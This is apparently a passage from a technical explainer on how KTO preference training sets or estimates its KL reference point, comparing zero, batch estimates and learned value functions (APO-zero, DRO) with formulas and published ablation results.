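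For this kind of model, an estimate may not be needed at all. In the standard formulation, each step draws the cleaner image from a normal distribution with a fixed variance s², and the policy and reference model differ only in its mean, μ_θ or μ_ref. The divergence for one step then has an exact formula:

KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2s²)

The trainer already computes both means for the loss, so it could calculate a separate reference point for every step at almost no cost.

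Unrelated pairs are also particularly noisy here. For a cleaner image y, the log-ratio is

r = (μ_θ − μ_ref) · (y − (μ_θ + μ_ref)/2) / s²

and it grows with the distance between y and the models' predictions. In one dimension, with s = 1 and means 0.1 apart, the true divergence is 0.005 nats. An unrelated value 50 units away has a log-ratio of +5 or −5, a thousand times larger.

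## Setting the reference point to zero or learning it

Instead of using a batch average, a developer can also fix the reference point at zero for the whole of training, which takes no extra compute. Another option is to train a second network to predict a baseline for each prompt, but this usually takes more compute than scoring mismatched pairs.

### When Ethayarajh and colleagues allow zero

Ethayarajh and colleagues permit ẑ0 = 0 only when the model has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the outputs that KTO will use as desirable examples, and that fine-tuned model is the reference model. They expect the estimate to approach zero quickly in this case, so computing it is unnecessary. If there was no fine-tuning, or if its data were not a subset of the KTO data, they say estimation is necessary.

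The argument is that the model has already learned what is desirable, so KTO mainly takes probability away from undesirable outputs. The model then spreads that probability across other outputs, which keeps the divergence small.

The loss supports the first part of this argument. At the first step all desirable outputs have the same gradient weight, so they contribute a constant times the supervised fine-tuning gradient on the same data. If the model was already fine-tuned on that data until the loss stopped falling, this gradient averages to zero, and the first updates come only from the undesirable outputs. After fine-tuning on other data, the gradients don't cancel, so KTO starts by raising the probability of the desirable outputs and any format they share, and the divergence can grow quickly. Developers usually stop fine-tuning after a few passes, so even with the same data the cancellation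 is only partial.

The scattering can also be put into numbers. Suppose undesirable outputs make up a share u of what the reference model writes. The policy removes them all and spreads their probability over the other outputs in proportion to what those had before. Every remaining output then has the same log-ratio, so

z0 = −log(1 − u)

Removing the undesirable outputs from the reference model and renormalising gives the smallest divergence of any policy that avoids them all. In the example with three outputs, removing the refusal gives 0.22 nats. If nine-tenths of the reference model's outputs are undesirable, z0 is 2.3 nats. Setting it to zero at β = 0.1 changes σ' by at most 9% of its peak, so zero would be a good approximation.

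But the KTO loss doesn't make the policy spread the probability evenly. The probability can collect on a few outputs that nobody rated, as in the earlier two-prompt example, where the true divergence reached 6.96 nats while the mismatched average stayed negative. The clamped estimate is zero whether the probability spreads out or collects. Fixing ẑ0 at zero is therefore a safe replacement for an estimate that would have been zero anyway, but this doesn't show that z0 is small.

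Zero is not necessarily the best value in this situation either. Jung and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the preferred responses, and their classifier still did better with BCO's shift than with a shift of zero.

### The KTO ablation without z0

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a constant reference point of zero on Zephyr-β-SFT, which they trained on UltraFeedback for one epoch.

| Benchmark | Before KTO | KTO, z0 fixed at zero | Standard KTO |
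|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.7 | 30.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 46.3 | 49.0 | 52.6 |
| TydiQA (multilingual questions) | 36.3 | 29.0 | 31.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 12.1 | 12.5 |
| Average | 35.9 | 38.1 | 39.9 |

Removing z0 lowers the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, but hardly changes MMLU and HumanEval. Without z0, KTO still gains 10.5 points on GSM8K, compared with 14.5 for standard KTO, and scores well above DPO's 40.0. Zephyr's developers had fine-tuned the starting model on a different dataset, UltraChat, so Ethayarajh and colleagues would expect a reference point of zero to do worse here.

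#### Does the drop exceed chance?

Ethayarajh and colleagues head this result with the claim that such changes make KTO "significantly worse", but they report no significance test for it. They also don't state how many GSM8K questions they used. All 15 GSM8K scores in the ablation's table are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 questions. The full test set of 1,319 questions would rarely give such round scores. Other scores in the paper, such as 57.92% and 76.42%, do fit the full set, with 764 and 1,008 correct answers.

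Correct answers fell from 107 to 99 out of 200, a drop of 4.0 percentage points. If the two scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of 5.0 points, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between two equally good models about 42% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 13.8 points to a gain of 5.8.

Both models presumably answered the same questions, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but the drop would be significant at the 5% level only if the models disagreed on no more than 12 of the 200 questions. They probably disagree on many more, because they were trained separately, each gets about half the answers right, and both generate answers at a temperature of 0.7. On the full test set, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the drop would be just significant at the 5% level.

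A 3.6-point drop on BIG-Bench Hard would need about 1,500 questions to be statistically significant. The full benchmark has 6,511, but the paper doesn't report how many were used here either. All six scores fell, which suggests a real effect, but they come from a single pair of training runs, and one unlucky run could lower them all.

The ablation tests whether KTO benefits from a nonzero reference point, not whether the estimate is accurate. A constant of 5 nats might have worked as well, and a sampled z0 might have worked better or worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not report how large ẑ0 was in the standard run. If the clamp held it at zero most of the time, the two runs were nearly the same and the gap is mostly noise.

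#### A later ablation

There is stronger evidence against zero in the ablation by Jindal and colleagues, described earlier, in which the batch mean beat zero by 5.3 to 9.3 points. They used about 1,500 test prompts and report a 90% confidence interval of 63.7% to 68.0% for their 65.9% win rate, which implies a standard error of 1.3 points. If the other win rates are equally precise, the gains are roughly three to five times the standard error of the difference. However, each setting was again trained only once, and the result supports the matched average, not KTO's estimate.

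### APO-zero is KTO with a reference point of zero

Hugging Face's TRL library offers the zero reference point under another name. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, propose a family of losses (APO) that specify whether the probability of each output should rise or fall. DPO specifies only that the preferred output should gain relative to the rejected one. Their APO-zero loss for a comparison is

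L = −σ( β · r(x,y_w) ) + σ( β · r(x,y_l) )

Each term contains one output, so the loss splits into a version for approval labels:

loss = −σ( β · r(x,y) ) if the output is desirable

loss = σ( β · r(x,y) ) if the output is undesirable

With z0 = 0 and both λs at 1, KTO's loss is 1 − σ(β·r) for a desirable output and 1 − σ(−β·r) = σ(β·r) for an undesirable one. Unpaired APO-zero's loss differs from this only by a constant, which has no gradient, so unpaired APO-zero and KTO without z0 are the same method. The ablation on Zephyr-β-SFT therefore tests both.

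In TRL the option is called "apo_zero_unpaired". It needs no mismatched pairs and therefore no extra scoring. Hugging Face also lifts two restrictions for this option, so a device may process one example at a time and the trainer may shuffle the data. However, TRL supports Liger Kernel, a set of memory-saving routines, only for the standard KTO loss.

#### The condition for using it

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the preferred outputs are better than the model's own. If the preferred outputs in a dataset score 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model's own 9, raising the probability of the preferred outputs would make the model worse. For such data they propose APO-down, which lowers the probability of both outputs, but the rejected one's more. Hugging Face gives the same condition for the unpaired loss, that the preferred outputs be better than the model's own.

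This is good advice, but it doesn't help a developer choose between zero and an estimate. The condition concerns whether training raises or lowers an output's probability, and in KTO the label determines that at any reference point. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues themselves warn that a KTO-style loss could damage a strong model trained on weaker outputs.

#### A direct comparison on paired data

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tested a paired version of KTO, which compares both log-ratios with the KL divergence. This version becomes APO-zero when the divergence is set to zero, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the reference point. They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1 for 18 epochs on each of four datasets, all built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows the change in accuracy on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known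 answers, averaged over the 18 saved checkpoints.

| Preferred and rejected outputs | Paired KTO, June 2024 version | APO-zero, June 2024 version | Paired KTO, August 2024 version | APO-zero, August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, ranked by a judge | −2.89 | −1.99 | +1.18 | +1.26 |
| The model's own answers, ranked by a judge | −0.51 | +0.02 | +1.13 | +2.19 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revision against the model's answer | +0.79 | +2.93 | +2.92 | +4.39 |
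| GPT-4-turbo's own answer against the model's answer | −5.21 | −2.72 | +0.50 | −12.02 |

APO-zero had the higher average in seven of the eight comparisons and collapsed in the eighth. It also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 with all four datasets, by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

This is the opposite of the result on Zephyr-β-SFT, even though Llama-3-8B-Instruct had not gone through the fine-tuning that Ethayarajh and colleagues require before setting ẑ0 to zero. The eight comparisons come from only four pairs of training runs, so they are weaker evidence than eight separate pairs would be. The main text gives no procedure for estimating the divergence. Any batch estimate was probably noisy with an effective batch size of 16, so paired KTO may have lost because its estimate was poor. The long training may also have favoured zero, because a rising reference point keeps the updates on desirable outputs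 going for longer.

### What zero assumes about a prompt

*PIPA* (2025) offers a different way to think about the reference point. It shows that KTO with β = 1 is equivalent to training a classifier in which the policy describes how good outputs are distributed and the reference model describes bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an output is good is

P(good | x,y) = σ( r(x,y) − z(x) )

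where z(x) is the logarithm of the odds that an answer to x is bad, before anyone has seen the answer. KTO sets these log-odds equal to the KL divergence.

Under this interpretation, z0 = 0 means that good and bad answers are equally likely for every prompt. A divergence of 2 nats means that 12% of answers are good, and one of 20 nats means that about two in a billion are. The share of good answers in a fixed dataset has no reason to fall sharply during training, so zero is more sensible when the labels are balanced. If one answer in ten were good, the reference point would be log 9, or about 2.2. The equivalence is only approximate for other values of β, but the interpretation suggests a reference point that varies by prompt and comes from the labels.

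### Learning a value for each prompt

Richemond and colleagues learn such a value in Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), although they derive it from the regularised objective and not from a classifier. Multiplying the earlier formula for the optimal log-ratio by β gives

β · r(x,y) = r*(x,y) − V*(x), with V*(x) = β · log Z(x)

DRO penalises any departure from this equation:

loss = ½ · ( r*(x,y) − V(x) − β · r(x,y) )²

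Here r* is the score in the data, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and V is a network trained at the same time as the policy. In the example with three outputs, V* is 0.155 and the full answer has a reward of 0.2, so the loss on that answer is zero when its log-ratio is (0.2 − 0.155)/0.1 = 0.45, the value in the first table.

The equation holds for each output separately, so it involves no average over the policy's outputs, and the outputs can come from any source. Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and V* are the only solution if the source can produce the same outputs as the reference model. Any finite dataset covers far fewer outputs than this condition requires.

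#### What V(x) stands for

V measures how well the reference model's outputs score on a prompt, with extra weight on the best ones. It doesn't depend on how far the policy has moved, so it is not an estimate of z0. Learning z0 in the same way would not work, because a network trained to predict log-ratios from prompts learns their average over the outputs in the data. To learn the divergence, the network would have to be trained on fresh outputs from the policy.

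For a given policy, the V with the lowest loss is the average of r*(x,y) − β · r(x,y) over the source's outputs for the prompt. If each prompt has only one output, V can equal the label on every example. The loss is then zero with all log-ratios at zero, and the policy receives no gradient. The method works on such data only if the network that predicts V generalises across similar prompts and does not memorise the labels. Richemond and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, where several outputs can share a prompt, so their results may not carry over to typical approval data.

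#### Errors in V can reverse an update

An update changes an output's log-probability in proportion to r* − V − β·r. For example, if an output has a thumbs-up (r* = 1) and a log-ratio of r = 4, and β = 0.1, then V = 0.3 gives +0.3 and the update makes the output more likely. But raising V to 0.8 gives −0.2, so the update makes the output less likely despite the thumbs-up. An error in KTO's reference point can't reverse the direction of a single output's update in this way.

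The squared loss doesn't saturate either. A thumbs-up on an output with a log-ratio of −40 gives a sum of 5 − V, so mislabelled examples can produce the largest updates in the batch.

Richemond and colleagues bound the harm. Let π_V be the policy that results from training with a fixed, imperfect V, μ the source of the data, and ε(x) the gap between V and the best value for that policy. Then

|log π_V(y|x) − log π*(y|x)| ≤ (2/β) · |ε(x)| · max over outputs of |1 − π_V/μ|

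If the data come from the policy itself, the last factor is zero and the error does no harm. If the policy is at most twice as likely as the source to produce any output, an error of 0.05 at β = 0.1 can shift log-probabilities by up to one nat. The factor grows without limit for outputs that the source almost never produces. For the same reason, they stress that leaving out V biases the update when the data come from another source, as well as increasing variance.

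#### Cost and results

If the value network is as large as the policy and reads the same text, it adds a forward and a backward pass, or three units. By the earlier count, a DRO step then takes seven units, against six for KTO with mismatched pairs and four with z0 = 0. Unlike the estimate, the network also needs memory for its gradients and optimiser state. A smaller network would need less computation and memory. Having the policy network also produce the values avoids most of the extra computation and memory, but it lowered the win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 55.5%.

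The experiments used T5 language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. With PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO's answers beat KTO's in 63.4% of cases for the smaller T5 model and 57.5% for the larger.

These figures are weak evidence about the reference point, because the two methods differ in their whole loss and had different information. DRO used UltraFeedback's numerical scores. For KTO, Richemond and colleagues turned each score into a label by comparing it with the average of its batch, so the same output could be desirable in one batch and undesirable in another. They also chose β = 5 for KTO, which was the best and highest of the three values they tried. At that β, if the estimate is off by one nat, an example whose log-ratio equals the true reference point gets less than 3% of the weight it should have, so KTO was unusually sensitive to errors in the estimate.

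A comparison within DRO is more informative. After 10,000 training steps, the version with one value for the whole batch had a win rate of 72.1% against the starting model, compared with 76.6% for the version with multiple values. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred the multiple-value version in 54.9% of cases. This suggests that sharing a baseline between prompts hurts performance, at least when the baseline can change the direction of an update. However, the paper describes the multiple-value version as using one value per token, so some of the gain may come from varying the baseline within each output.

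### Which errors each option removes

| Error in the batch estimate | Reference point fixed at zero | Learned V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from a source other than the policy | Replaced by an error equal to the whole divergence, always too low | Absent at the exact optimum, but makes errors in V harmful |
| Upward shift from clamping | Removed | Removed |
| Noise from small microbatches | Removed | Replaced by the error of a network that is still learning |
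| One value for all prompts | Remains | Removed if the network distinguishes the prompts |
| New risks | No response as the policy moves | Reversed updates, memorised labels |

Setting the reference point to zero is more accurate than using the clamped mismatched average while the policy is close to the reference model, and remains so for longer when the microbatches are small. Suppose the mismatched average is normally distributed around the true z0, with no off-policy bias. These assumptions favour the average, but after clamping, its root-mean-square error is larger than that of a constant zero until z0 exceeds about 0.84 standard errors. With the earlier spread of 20 nats per pair, that threshold is 8.4 nats for four pairs and 3.0 nats for 32.
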